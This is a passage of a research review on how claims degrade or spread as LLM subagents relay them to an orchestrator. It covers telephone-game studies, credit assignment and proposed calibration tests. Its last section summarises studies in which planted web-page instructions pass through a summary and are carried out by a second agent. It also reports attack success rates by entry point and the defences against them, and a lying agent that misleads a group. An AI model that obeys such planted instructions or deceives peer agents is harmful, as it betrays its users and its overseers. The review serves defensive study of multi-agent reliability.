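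Explaining the rule in the prompt didn't work either. It raised the rate of changed verdicts in 14 of 15 comparisons, mostly because the models answered "not enough information" more often. The prompt also advised them to search further when they had only low-trust evidence.

### Credit for a single message

An orchestrator usually learns from the result of a whole task. Suppose it reads twenty reports, downgrades the library, and the project fails. To teach the orchestrator anything about its sources, the training process has to identify which report was responsible, a problem known as credit assignment.

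Zhang's (2026) survey of work up to May 2026, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, explains why this training is so hard. One reward at the end of a task may have to cover more than a thousand steps, which leaves very little signal for each. The steps also differ greatly in importance, since one objection can save a plan while hundreds of routine messages change nothing. And the record of a run doesn't show what would have happened without a particular subagent. Of the 84 works Zhang selected, only two attached a training signal to individual messages, and only one estimated what would have happened if a message had been different.

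A simple way to measure an agent's contribution is to remove the agent and see how the result changes. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* to train pairs of agents on mathematics, because a shared reward can let one agent do little and still get credit for the other's work. It often improved the results, though the gains varied between models and datasets. But by removing subagent B, the orchestrator can learn only how much B's presence affected the result, not whether B should have written "one user suspects a flaw" instead of "version 4.2 has a flaw".

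The method Zhang singled out makes that comparison. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) go back to the point just before a message, have the same agent write several alternatives, and run the rest of the task several times from each. Suppose the project succeeds in one of four runs after "version 4.2 has a flaw" and in three of four after "one user suspects a flaw". The first message gets a credit of 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, and the second gets +0.5.

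The method worked well with two agents. Credit from four runs per message had a rank correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on sixteen runs, while a model trained to predict the credit reached 0.29. Chen and colleagues also used the method to train a two-agent team, which solved 82.8% of the problems in a mathematics test, compared with 74.5% for a team trained with one shared score for all its decisions.

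Longer chains are a problem. Chen and colleagues split the runs in half and compared how the opening agent's messages ranked in each half. The rank correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. It fell mainly because the first message in the ten-agent chain made almost no difference to the result, though the noise also roughly doubled between two and ten agents. Length isn't the only factor, since a four-turn workflow scored 0.46 and a three-agent chain only 0.16. Still, the signal may be weakest for the earliest hops, and the claim in the library example lost its "may" at the first hop.

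The method also requires a record of everything the later agents read. If a subagent consults a live website that has since changed, rerunning the task no longer gives a fair comparison.

Even perfectly assigned credit would measure how useful a message was, not how likely it was to be true. If version 4.2 is sound but a false report leads the orchestrator to downgrade it, the project may still pass all its tests. The report then doesn't reduce the reward, so training gives the orchestrator no reason to doubt the next one. To teach the orchestrator how much to believe a report, developers would have to reward accurate beliefs directly, on tasks where they know the truth.

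### Orchestrators trained in practice

Little is public about how companies train their orchestrators. The clearest case in Zhang's survey is Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose orchestrator can direct up to 100 subagents over 1,500 steps. In the first stage of training, the developers kept the subagents fixed and trained only the orchestrator. They rewarded it for the result of the task, with bonuses for dividing work in a way that saved time and for having its subagents finish. They reduced the bonuses to zero during training so that the orchestrator wouldn't start pointless subagents to collect them. Neither bonus depended on how well the orchestrator judged reports, so any skill at this would have to come from the reward for results. Zhang found no public account of whether OpenAI and Anthropic train the orchestration itself in Codex and Claude Code.

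In most of the surveyed systems that train how reports are combined, a language model summarises the reports. Zhang found none that explicitly models how uncertain the subagents' claims are. However, the survey is one person's selection, and more systems have appeared since. *E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trains an orchestrator by branching from the same point in a task and comparing how different plans turn out. The rewards cover correct answers, cost and whether plans can run. The orchestrator outperformed the strongest alternatives by 0.7 to 3.8 points on seven benchmarks, and it also worked with agents that weren't used in its training. But it chose agents based on descriptions of their abilities, costs and tools, and no reward covered how it weighed their reports.

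Training with fixed subagents makes learning more stable, but the orchestrator may learn habits of trust that suit only those subagents. Zhang also warns that an orchestrator may send nearly all its work to one subagent that is slightly better than the rest. It then learns little about the others, and has nothing to compare the preferred subagent with if that subagent gets worse.

### A test for learning from the path

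A limited search of 2026 preprints found no study that trains an orchestrator on the length or make-up of a relay path. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) comes closest. It borrows from the study of hadith, reports about the Prophet Muhammad that passed through chains of named narrators. The system grades every agent in a chain and caps trust in the claim at the lowest grade, although an independent chain can restore that trust. In its evaluation, the system quarantined every chain that contained a rejected narrator. But it applies a fixed rule from outside the models, and the cap alone ignores the chain's length. If five hops are each 90% reliable, the cap is 90%, while multiplying the reliabilities gives 59%.

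The following test is this report's own proposal, and would show whether an orchestrator can learn to weigh a path:

1. **Known truth.** Write pages about invented software libraries, so that no model can know the answers from memory. Half the libraries have a flaw, and nine in ten pages are right about it.
2. **Independent length.** Send each page through zero to five language models, and choose the number at random. Some of the models copy, some summarise, and some run a test on the library. The orchestrator receives the final claim and a description of the path.
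3. **New paths.** Train on some lengths and some models, then test on longer chains and on models from other companies.
4. **Exchanged labels.** Keep the claim fixed and change the description of its path, for example from one summary to five. Separately, exchange the names of two equally reliable models, since orchestrators may favour familiar brands or model families.
5. **Changing sources.** Make one relay model less accurate halfway through a series of tasks, and measure how many reports the orchestrator needs to notice.
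6. **Scoring by calibration.** Have the orchestrator state a probability that the library has a flaw, and reward it for accuracy over many claims.

The path length should be chosen at random because, as in the first view, a long path weakens a report but isn't evidence against it. At an error rate of 5% per hop, an orchestrator should put the probability of the flaw at 74% if it reads "flaw" after five hops and at 26% if it reads "no flaw". An orchestrator that had learned "long paths carry false claims" would lower its estimate in the first case but raise it in the second, perhaps past 50%. The test should therefore include both "flaw" and "no flaw" reports.

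For the same reason, swapping the labels should move an estimate towards or away from 50%, but never across it. If the two models are equally reliable, the estimate shouldn't move at all.

A reward for right answers alone can't teach an orchestrator how confident to be. If it reads "flaw" after five hops and answers "flaw", it is right 74% of the time, whether its confidence is 74% or 100%. The Brier score does take confidence into account. It is the squared difference between the stated probability of a flaw and the truth (1 for a flaw, 0 for none). The average penalty is 0.19 for a stated probability of 74% and 0.26 for 100%. Always stating 50% would be perfectly calibrated but useless, and its penalty is 0.25.

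The test would have to be much larger than Zhou and colleagues' tests. On the same assumptions, reports are right 79% of the time after three hops and 74% after five. Researchers would need about 1,100 separate claims at each chain length to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

A test of this approach should compare the trained orchestrator with an untrained one that sees the same path descriptions, and with the flip formula using error rates measured on the training chains. If training helps only on the chain lengths and models it covered, the formula is the better choice, because it extends to any length and needs only a new error rate for a new model. Training would be worthwhile if the orchestrator also did better on new paths, for instance by noticing from a claim's wording that a summary had introduced an error.

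## Do claims degrade with every hop?

Discounting a claim by the length of its path assumes that it degrades each time a model passes it on. Since 2024, researchers have tested this with versions of the telephone game, in which each model passes on the message it received from the previous one. Some chains lost two thirds of the facts, others lost almost none, and in one experiment later models corrected earlier ones.

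### The first telephone games

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, borrowed their design from research on how stories change as people retell them. They gave a model a text written by a person, passed its output to a fresh copy of the same model with the same instruction, and repeated this for 50 rounds. They used 20 starting texts and six models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B. In some chains the instruction was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning. In others it was to continue the text or take inspiration from it.

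Perez and colleagues measured each text's length, difficulty, toxicity and positivity, then fitted a straight line to predict each property's final value from its starting value. Suppose that texts with a positivity of 0 end at 0.4 and texts with a positivity of 1 end at 0.6. The line then has a slope of 0.2, and a text that starts at 0.5 stays there. They call this point an attractor. A flatter line means a stronger attractor, because the final value depends less on the starting value.

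Open-ended instructions produced stronger attractors than restrictive ones, and toxicity had stronger attractors than length. The experiment showed that many small changes can add up in one direction, but it did not measure whether the texts preserved the original facts.

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested whether claims degrade with every hop. They had small models, with seven to nine billion parameters, translate short English documents into another language and back 100 times. To score each new version, they split it into single statements and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check these against the original.

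Chains through French, German or Dutch lost facts much more slowly than chains through Thai, which lost them fastest. In the hardest setting, each round went through four other languages and used two models at random. After 10 rounds, or 50 translations, only 5.4% of the statements still agreed with the original.

One of the Thai chains began with a lorry driver who was fined after his load fell off and wrecked a car worth £50,000. By round 10, the text described a bus that had received a $50,000 fine. By round 100, it described a small car that had received $50,000 in compensation after a large rock hit it and caused an explosion. The figure 50,000 remained in every round, but it changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to a payment. An orchestrator that saw a precise figure in such a report would have no reason to suspect that its meaning had changed.

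Mohamed and colleagues preserved more facts by using stricter translation prompts and by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing words. With the temperature near zero, a French chain lost a little in its first two rounds and then hardly changed. But in a separate test, English documents still drifted when these models rephrased them, even though the researchers had asked the models to preserve the full meaning.

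### What survives when models pass on the important parts

Subagents constantly decide what is worth passing on, whereas they seldom translate a text back and forth. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested this selection with Gemini 3.0 Flash. They told each model to "share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent" and ran each chain of 100 relays 100 times. Their five studies covered facts, certainty, differing perspectives, political arguments and emotion.

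For the study of facts, they wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and tracked 26 details in it. On average, about nine remained at the end. Which ones remained depended strongly on the kind of detail. The half-life in the table is the number of relays after which half the details of that kind had gone:

| Kind of detail | Examples from the article | Half-life in relays |
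|---|---|---|
| Places, organisations, sums of money, quantities | Riverside, $4.7 million, 35 new jobs | About 100 or more |
| People, dates, vote counts | Susan Park, September 2026, a 6–3 vote | 7 to 57 |
| Percentages, quotations, durations, opinions, hedges | 62% support, "cost overruns", "likely to increase" | 1 to 3 |

The article's percentages vanished quickly, but its other numbers lasted. The sum of money was central to the story, while the percentages came from a survey and an earlier project mentioned near the end. Since Ghafouri and Ferrara used only one article for this study, they can't tell whether a detail lasted because of its type or because of its importance to the story. The perfect survival rate for place names, for instance, is based on a single word, "Riverside". In a report about a faulty library, the version number would probably last because the report is about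 that version.

The losses also came early. After 20 relays, the chains had lost about two thirds of the details and were close to their final level. If every relay had removed the same share, a chain that ended with 34% of the details after 100 relays would still have had about 21 of the 26 after 20. The models quickly cut the article down to a short core and then mostly repeated it. A single rate of loss per hop would therefore be far too low for the first few relays, which matter most to an orchestrator, and too high for the later ones.

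These survival figures also cannot replace the error rate in the flip formula, which is how often a claim that arrives has a different meaning from the original. The study of facts did not measure that rate. As the texts shrank from 195 words to about 50, models mostly deleted details and seldom replaced them. If a subagent drops the survey result, the orchestrator never reads it, but the claims that do arrive may be as reliable as before.

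Deletion does make the remaining claims less reliable when it removes something that qualified them, such as a hedge, the name of the person who made the claim, or a reply that disputes it. The hedges in the article had a half-life of one relay. In the study of differing perspectives, the starting text described three views of how organisations should handle personal data. After 100 relays, an average of 0.91 of the three views remained, and 41% of the texts no longer mentioned that each approach had drawbacks. The original attributed views to people, but the later texts tended to present a framework for understanding the issue. When political arguments competed in one text, the strong ones survived and weaker but valid ones disappeared. The maintainer's reply that nobody could reproduce the flaw would be at risk too, because a model might judge it less important than the warning.

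### How tentative claims gain confidence

Ghafouri and Ferrara call it certainty inflation when a claim loses its hedge but otherwise survives, as happened to the post about version 4.2. Their news article gives only indirect evidence of it, because its opinions disappeared as fast as its hedges. When a model drops a whole sentence, it loses the hedge but does not overstate anything.

Their second study tested certainty directly. They wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, with the same content but different degrees of confidence, from calling the link speculative to calling it a biological certainty. On a certainty scale from 0 to 10, the texts started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 relays, all ten had average scores close to 4.4.

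The cautious texts did become more confident, by up to 1.8 points, but they ended at a moderate level, slightly more confident than a starting text that used words like "typically" and "generally". The confident texts became milder, by up to 2.6 points. So a chain like this would probably turn "version 4.2 may have a flaw" into something like "version 4.2 has a reported flaw", and it might soften a maintainer's firm warning to similar wording.

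This means that after many relays of this kind, an orchestrator can tell very little from a report's wording about how sure the source was. At the end of the chains, texts from the more confident half of the originals still scored slightly higher than the others. But someone who picked one text from each group and guessed that the more assertive one had the more confident original would be right only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

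The researchers scored certainty only at every tenth relay, so it is less clear how much of this happens within three or four relays. The best evidence for short chains is the half-life of the hedges in the news article.

Ghafouri and Ferrara showed participants either the original texts or versions that had been relayed 100 times. People did not notice what was missing from the relayed versions. They rated those versions as more credible and more polished, but remembered fewer facts from them.

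### Copying a message in full

In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) tested a stricter task. Each model had to pass on a complete set of instructions for a colleague, such as a plan for moving software to a new server. Each set contained twelve invented facts, including names, deadlines, quantities and things the colleague must not do. Every model after the first saw only the previous message. After each of six hops, a strong model answered twelve questions from the message alone, and software compared its answers with the original facts.

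When DeepSeek-v4-flash relayed the messages, at least 97.3% of the facts survived all six hops, whatever the message format. Most of the small loss occurred when the first model converted the instructions into the required format, and the messages barely changed after that. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a far smaller model, kept between 61% and 82% of the facts.

Zeng compared five formats. One was ordinary prose, and another was prose with an added instruction to include every fact and copy names, numbers and codes exactly. The third was JSON with the same six fields each time. The last two were lines of subject, predicate and object, and lines that each paired a label with a value. The table uses a stricter count, in which a fact survives only if its exact wording is still in the message. The strong model here is MiMo-v2.5-pro, which Zeng used for a partial repeat of the experiment:

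| Format | Strong model, hop 1 | Strong model, hop 6 | Small model, hop 1 | Small model, hop 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose with precision instruction | 99.9% | 99.5% | 94.7% | 81.5% |
| Ordinary prose | 96.4% | 95.1% | 87.3% | 70.7% |
| JSON with fixed fields | 99.9% | 100.0% | 84.2% | 80.0% |
| Subject, predicate, object | 98.7% | 98.8% | 83.0% | 64.5% |
| Label and value | 90.6% | 90.7% | 72.5% | 59.3% |

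The strong model's columns are nearly identical, so extra hops did almost no harm. Its score for labels and values is low mostly because harmless rewording counts as a loss here.

The small model lost many facts when it first sorted the instructions into JSON fields, but few after that. With prose, it did well at first but lost more facts with each hop. Zeng suggests that fixed fields help because each fact always has the same place. Structure in general can't have this benefit, since the two line-based formats lost facts about as fast as prose did.

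For a short path, the precision instruction seems the better choice. It kept the most facts with both models, and with the strong model its messages were 26% shorter than JSON. If losses continued at the same rate, JSON would overtake it only after nine or ten hops through the small model. Zeng proposes having a strong model write the JSON once and letting small models pass it on, but did not test this.

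Of the facts that the small model had right after the first hop, it still had 94% right after the sixth with JSON and between 74% and 85% with the other formats. That is a loss of about 1% to 6% per hop. The 5% used in the earlier calculations is therefore plausible for a very small model, but much too high for a strong one that copies a message in full. This comparison is approximate because Zeng counted both missing and changed facts as errors.

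Some facts did change. In three of the five formats, the small model's messages contained the right words three to five percentage points more often than they supported the right answers. Zeng takes this as a sign that names and numbers survived but became attached to the wrong things, as the £50,000 did in the lorry story.

A subagent usually has other work besides passing on messages, so Zeng asked the strong model to analyse which item was most urgent before writing each message. The messages became 24% to 53% longer, but the number of surviving facts hardly changed. This is only partly reassuring, because Zeng still told the model to pass on everything, and software removed the analysis before the next hop.

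### A wrong name lasts as long as a right one

Accurate copying also preserves mistakes. In another experiment with the small model, Zeng let each chain run for three hops, then split it into two branches and replaced a person's name with a plausible wrong one in one branch. The other branch kept the right name, and both ran for three more hops.

The wrong name survived in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format, and the right name in 86% to 100%. Since the two names survived at similar rates, an orchestrator can't infer that a claim is true because it came through several hops intact, or that it is false because it took a long path.

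Zeng also checked whether one wrong name led the models to make mistakes in the other eleven facts, and found no sign that it did. The experiment could have missed a small effect, especially in ordinary prose, where the data are compatible with a loss of up to 13 points.

A wrong name is especially hard to catch because nothing else in the message contradicts it. A model might notice a deadline that falls before the start date or a total that doesn't match its parts, but Zeng did not test such inconsistencies. The experiment also included only the 164 of 200 chains in which the right name had reached the third hop.

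### A collapse at the first handoff

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) reports the steepest fall in accuracy. Working alone, GPT-4.1 mini correctly answered 90.7% of 200 exam questions with four possible answers each. Accuracy was 41.2% with two models in a row, 43.5% with three, and 22.5% with five, about what guessing would give.

Most of the loss in these figures occurred at the first handoff. Guessing gives 25% accuracy, so that handoff reduced the model's margin over chance from 65.7 points to 16.2. If the next handoff had cut that margin by the same proportion, accuracy would have fallen to 29%, but it stayed about the same.

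The design explains why so much was lost at the first handoff. The researchers told the first model not to answer the question and showed each later model only the message from the previous stage. The last model had to choose A, B, C or D without seeing the question or the options. A message could therefore be accurate but leave out information the last model needed.

Ao and colleagues used 50 of the questions to compare two ways of passing information through a chain of three models. The last model chose correctly 58.1% of the time when the models wrote prose, and 75.2% of the time when they passed on a probability for each of the four answers. The probabilities also let the first model show which answer it favours, which probably explains part of the improvement.

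An orchestrator is in a better position than the last model in this experiment, because it knows its own question. The risk is greater with subagents in the middle of a path. If subagent B doesn't know that the user is deciding whether to replace version 4.2, it may leave out the one detail that decision depends on.

### Chains that correct mistakes

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found that text improved along the chain, at least by one measure. Two or three models wrote in turn about subjects such as photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. The researchers split each answer into separate claims and scored their lack of factual support from 0 (fully supported) to 1 (unsupported). In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first model to 0.272 for the last.

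The fall from 0.422 to 0.272 could simply mean that Llama 3 70B makes fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.3. Each model's average score exactly matches the average for one position, so in the main experiment GPT-5.3 must always have written first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third.

A smaller comparison shows that position also matters. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.418 when it wrote first, and 0.326 and 0.338 when the researchers put it last. Seeing the other models' answers apparently helped it, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

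The researchers also followed individual claims from one model to the next. The later model corrected 35% of them and made another 19% less wrong. It left 21% unchanged, made 7% worse and deleted 11%. In about 4% of cases, it spoiled or removed a correct claim. This may partly explain why factual accuracy fell slightly, from 78.9% to 76.9%, although the number of unsupported claims went down.

Every model in these chains could read the original request and all the earlier answers, and could draw on what it had learned about the subject in training. The later models therefore had their own evidence when they revised the text. Subagent B had none about version 4.2.

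Ao and colleagues used search tools to measure the value of new evidence. The model already answered 90.7% of the exam questions correctly, and access to Wikipedia did not improve its accuracy. On questions about 200 invented entities, a lookup tool raised accuracy from 24.3% to 82.7%.

### Why the experiments disagree

Zeng argues that a chain collapses when its models have to transform the content or are too weak to copy it. This fits most of the results. DeepSeek-v4-flash lost almost nothing when told to pass on everything, while Gemini 3.0 Flash lost most of the details when told to pick out the important parts. But the two experiments also used different texts, models and chain lengths, and nobody has given the same model the same text with both instructions.

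The evidence on the model itself is better, because Zeng gave the same messages to a strong model and a weak one. But the two differed in more than size, since the weak model came from another company and ran in a compressed form that saves memory but can reduce quality. Mohamed and colleagues' rephrasing test suggests that model strength and instructions interact. Small models drifted even when the prompt asked them to preserve the full meaning, so a strict instruction helps only if the model can follow it.

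*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) raises a more general doubt about instructions. It reviews 576 studies in which groups of language models imitate social behaviour, and finds that about half of the prompts imposed constraints that decided the outcome in advance. Of the studies on the spread of information and misinformation that gave enough detail to judge, only 35% avoided this. The reviewers also repeated five experiments under stricter rules and report that some well-known effects, including the decay of messages in the telephone game, disappeared or reversed. They criticise studies, including Perez and colleagues', that merely tell models to paraphrase, because people absorb a story and retell it from memory.

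Their main concern is whether we can learn anything about people from such experiments. This criticism matters less for orchestrators, because developers do give subagents instructions, often including a request to summarise. But it does show that no experiment can measure how fast language models lose information in general. "Share the important parts" and "pass on every fact" are different tasks, so we can learn little about the loss rate for one from the rate for the other.

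The review also reports that six recent models, given only the instructions from these studies, correctly inferred what the experiment was about in 65% of cases. A model that recognises a telephone game might copy more carefully than it would in ordinary work, and none of the relay experiments rules this out.

Real subagents both summarise and relay. The first one often condenses its source far more than any model did in these experiments. A later subagent may pass that report on almost unchanged or condense it again. The material can therefore be summarised once on one path and four times on another with the same number of hops.

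### What the number of hops can predict

A longer path has more places for a weak model or a careless summary, but the number of hops otherwise predicts very little. In Zeng's experiment alone, the share of facts lost over six hops ranged from zero to 39%, depending on the model and the format.

The first hop deserves the most attention. Most of the damage occurred at the first handoff in Ao and colleagues' chains, and at the first conversion in Zeng's chains with a strong model. Ghafouri and Ferrara's article also lost most of its details early. In the library example, the orchestrator should check how subagent A turned the page into a sentence more carefully than it checks a later subagent that copied that sentence. But subagent B condensed the claim a second time, so the orchestrator should lower its confidence again for that step.

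The right discount also depends on the claim. A name or version number at the centre of a report is likely to arrive intact. Summaries tend to drop hedges, sources and objections, so the orchestrator should be more suspicious of a report that has none. Their absence is only weak evidence that the original lacked them.

None of these experiments tested the strongest current models on a subagent's usual task, which is to read a long source and report what matters for someone else's question. A direct test would use long invented documents, each containing firm claims, hedged claims and claims that another passage disputes. Each document would go through chains of one to five models, with three different instructions: pass on every fact, share the important parts, or answer a particular question in 100 words. The test would compare a strong model with a small one on the same documents.

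The scoring would have to distinguish whether a claim at each hop was missing, unchanged, more certain, less certain or different in meaning. Most of the earlier studies combined these outcomes. The researchers should also record whether a disputed claim arrived with the objection to it. For an orchestrator, the most important result would be how often a claim that arrives still means what the source said.

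To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% rate of changed claims from a 2% rate, the researchers would need about 2,300 claims for each condition, and somewhat more if mistakes cluster within documents. The effort is worthwhile because, for a source that is right nine times in ten, an error rate of 1% per hop would lower the likelihood ratio from 9 to 7.1 after three hops, while 2% would lower it to 5.8.

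## Does planted or false content fade or spread along a chain?

If manipulation fades as models pass it on, an orchestrator may be safer reading a claim relayed through many models than reading the attacker's page. If it spreads, longer chains are more dangerous, because each model that repeats the claim hides its origin and makes it sound like a colleague's finding. When models simply copied a message, Zeng's wrong names lasted about as long as the right ones, so copying alone won't remove a falsehood, and something in the receiving model has to resist it.

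To help the orchestrator, the fading would also have to remove a larger share of planted content than of honest content. Suppose one in ten warnings about software libraries is planted. If planted and honest warnings each reach the orchestrator half the time, one in ten of those it reads is still planted, and it has lost half the honest ones. If honest warnings get through 80% of the time and planted ones 20%, planted warnings make up less than 3% of what arrives. Most experiments measure only how much planted content survives, so they can't distinguish these cases.

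### Ten comments and three models

*Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, 2026) follows a slanted judgement through chains of three models. Its 32 cases come from Taiwan's 2025 campaigns to recall 31 legislators and a mayor. In each case, a model read background from Wikipedia and the officials' own Facebook posts, then judged whether voters should remove the official. It chose one of seven positions, from strongly against recall (scored −1) to strongly for it (+1), and gave a confidence level and a short reason. The next model received this judgement and the same background, then made its own judgement.

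The researchers ran GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in all six possible orders, plus three chains with the same model in every position. In the main condition, only the first model also read ten real comments from the social network Threads, which the researchers had selected to lean heavily towards recall. They also ran each chain without the comments and measured the comments' effect as the difference between the two runs.

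The comments moved the first model by +0.171, about half a step on the seven-point scale. The shift was +0.105 at the second model and +0.078 at the third, so two handoffs removed 54% of the original shift. The first handoff removed 39%, but the second removed only 26% of what was left, so a longer chain might never remove the rest.

The size of the shift depended heavily on which model read the comments. Claude moved by +0.28, GPT by +0.17 and Gemini by +0.07, while the order of the models made no detectable difference. A second set of comments, which leaned against recall, produced shifts that also shrank along the chain, from −0.066 to −0.058 to −0.047, but the first shift was too small to distinguish reliably from chance. When all three models could read the pro-recall comments, the shift at the later positions was 0.032 larger than when only the first model could, so keeping untrusted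 text out of later contexts helped somewhat.

Most of the influence travelled in the written reasons. Hsu and colleagues repeated the main condition with different handoffs and measured how far the later models ended up from the judgement they made on the background alone:

| What each model passed on | Average drift at the later models |
|---|---|
| Verdict, confidence and reason | +0.097 |
| Reason only | +0.067 |
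| Verdict and confidence only | +0.021 |

A reason can also reveal the verdict in words, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the argument from that of its tone or conclusion. Still, the result raises a problem for the second view, that subagents should explain themselves. An explanation helps the orchestrator understand an honest doubt, but it also makes a slanted judgement more likely to persuade the next reader. An exact quotation from the source is safer than a subagent's account of why it was convinced.

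A GPT-4.1 judge classified only 4.9% of the first model's reasons as restating a specific claim from the comments. The other 95.1% still came with an average shift of +0.147. Their tone had become more negative in 28 of the 32 cases, which suggests that the comments changed how the model weighed the background more than what it cited. A provenance record would be of little use here, because it tracks claims and the reasons usually didn't repeat a planted one.

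More comments didn't produce a larger shift, even at fifty or a hundred, but more extreme comments did. A harsh set of ten moved the first model by +0.205, and a mild set moved it by +0.104. The earlier calculation in which an attacker wins by adding posts therefore applies mainly when subagents report each post separately. The number of posts may have little effect on a single model that reads them all together.

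### Re-anchoring on the evidence

Hsu and colleagues explain the shrinking shift by re-anchoring, in which a receiver moves from an inherited judgement back toward what its own evidence implies. They had recorded each model's judgement of each case from the background alone. In 366 of 576 handoffs, the inherited position differed from the receiver's own judgement. In those 366, the receiver changed the position 42% of the time and returned exactly to its own judgement 22% of the time. On average, it moved 24% of the way back, so a model that would have been neutral but inherited a position of +0.67 would end at about +0.51.

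The correction grew from 0.128 when the two positions were one step apart to 0.222 when they were at least three steps apart. But one step is 0.33 on this scale and three steps are 1.0, so the correction fell from about 38% of the gap to at most 22%. A larger share of the gap therefore remained when the inherited judgement was more extreme.

Receivers copied the inherited position 53% of the time when it came from a different model and 76% of the time when it came from a copy of themselves. This is only a weak reason to mix models along a path, because chains of identical models also reduced the shift. Their later positions were slightly worse than those of mixed chains (+0.116 compared with +0.079), but the difference could be due to chance.

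The conditions favoured correction because every receiver had the full background and a prompt telling it to use the previous judgement "for reference only" and form its own from the evidence. In contrast, subagent B in the library example had no background on version 4.2 and no instruction to reconsider anything.

Re-anchoring may also remove good information. If the first model had read a genuine court ruling that was missing from the background, the later models might have discounted it as they did the comments. Hsu and colleagues didn't test this. There is no agreed right answer on whether voters should recall an official, so a smaller shift isn't necessarily a more accurate judgement. The experiment covered three hops, one political topic and one run of each chain, with models that are now more than a year old.

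### Planted instructions

Planted instructions tend either to be dropped at the first summary or to get through and be carried out. In *Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026), one agent read a web page and wrote a summary to shared memory, which a second agent used to send a report. The page contained an instruction to send something to an outside address, marked with a unique code so Wang could track it. The instruction reached shared memory in none of 40 runs with Claude models, 3 of 20 with GPT-5-mini, and all 8 runs each with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek. Whenever it reached the memory, the second agent carried it out.

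The outcome therefore depended on which model wrote the summary. In a small follow-up, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a memory that GPT-4o-mini had contaminated, and it carried out the instruction in two of three runs. Haiku had always left such text out when it summarised a web page itself, so it may be less likely to reject instructions in another model's notes, though three runs prove little. Wang used one type of task and openly worded instructions, so the Claude models' perfect record may not hold against subtler instructions.

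In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that planted text weakened over chains of up to five hops when models retold it, but survived intact when they passed on a reference to it. Storing exact quotations, as the second view recommends, also preserves planted text. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) identifies the first hop as the main barrier to spread and attributes later losses more to omission than to rewording.

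For a comparison of entry points, Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, built a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. An orchestrator directed agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. The researchers tried 14 kinds of attack with 50 different texts each, on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. An attack succeeded if an agent did something outside its permitted role. For each kind, they reported the rate for whichever model did worst:

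| Entry point | Success with prompt rules only | With all four defences |
|---|---|---|
| User's input | 19% | 3.8% |
| Results from tools, such as documents | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 1.2% |
| Orchestrator's coordination of the work | 28% | 3.4% |

Attacks thus succeeded more often through messages between agents than through the user's own input, but less often than through documents. Paul and Nandy used different attacks at each entry point and didn't follow one attack along a path, so their results don't show that attacks lost a quarter of their strength on the way from a document to another agent.

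Their most effective defence for messages was to have each agent sign what it sends and attach a record of the agents and task behind it. This alone reduced the 31% to 2.8%. They also filtered text at the boundaries between agents, limited each agent to the tools its role needs, and monitored unusual message patterns. They report that all four defences together reduced overall success from 31.2% to 4.2%, although the figures in the table average 3.2% when weighted by the number of attack types.

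A signature can stop a forged message, but it can't stop a planted instruction that a subagent repeats in its own words, because the subagent signs that too. The gain therefore probably depends on how many of the test attacks relied on forgery. Multi-CaMeL doesn't have this weakness, because it keeps untrusted text out of written instructions. Neither defence would help much with a false statement about version 4.2, because an agent that believes and repeats it is still acting within its role.

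Longer or more complicated arrangements weren't reliably safer or riskier. *ACIArena* (An, Li et al., 2026) ran 1,356 attack cases against six multi-agent systems, each with one malicious agent. Attacks meant to hijack a programming task succeeded 48% of the time against AgentVerse but 20% against CAMEL, which had the same number of agents. The paper attributes CAMEL's resistance to critic agents and limits on which agents can answer each other. But CAMEL solved only 14% of the programming tasks when nobody attacked it, so it resisted partly because it was bad at carrying out instructions of any kind. These tests also used older models.

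### One false witness

In a study where agents had to pool what they knew, false testimony spread much further than the slanted comments did. For *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) wrote 120 stories in which someone moves an object several times. Five agents each saw only some of the moves, but together they could work out where the object ended up. Exactly two saw the last move. The researchers ran each story with everyone honest and again with one of these two lying, using groups of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok-4.5.

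They counted the final votes of the other four agents. A majority found the right place in 72.5% of the honest runs and 14.2% of the runs with a liar. In about half of the failures with a liar, a majority chose the place the liar had named. In the rest, the agents reached no agreement or decided they couldn't tell.

The gap between honest and deceived groups had already reached 85% of its final size after the agents read one another's testimony, before any discussion. Three rounds of discussion then raised the share of correct majorities in the honest groups by 11 percentage points. In the deceived groups, discussion mainly turned uncertainty into agreement with the liar, and the liar's answer gained a majority in another 16% of runs.

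The agents mentioned the two witnesses about equally often, but 70.7% of their statements endorsed the lie and 25.4% the honest account. In matched runs where the lying witness told the truth instead, 61.4% endorsed that witness's account, so the lie won more endorsement than the truth from the same source. The lie also spread further from its source. Yan and colleagues counted one step when an agent cited a testimony directly, two when it cited another agent's message about it, and so on. By the third round, agents who relied only on the lie were an average of 2.66 steps from the original testimony, compared with 1.33 for those who relied only on the honest account. An orchestrator that counted how many agents endorsed each account would have found more support for the false one.

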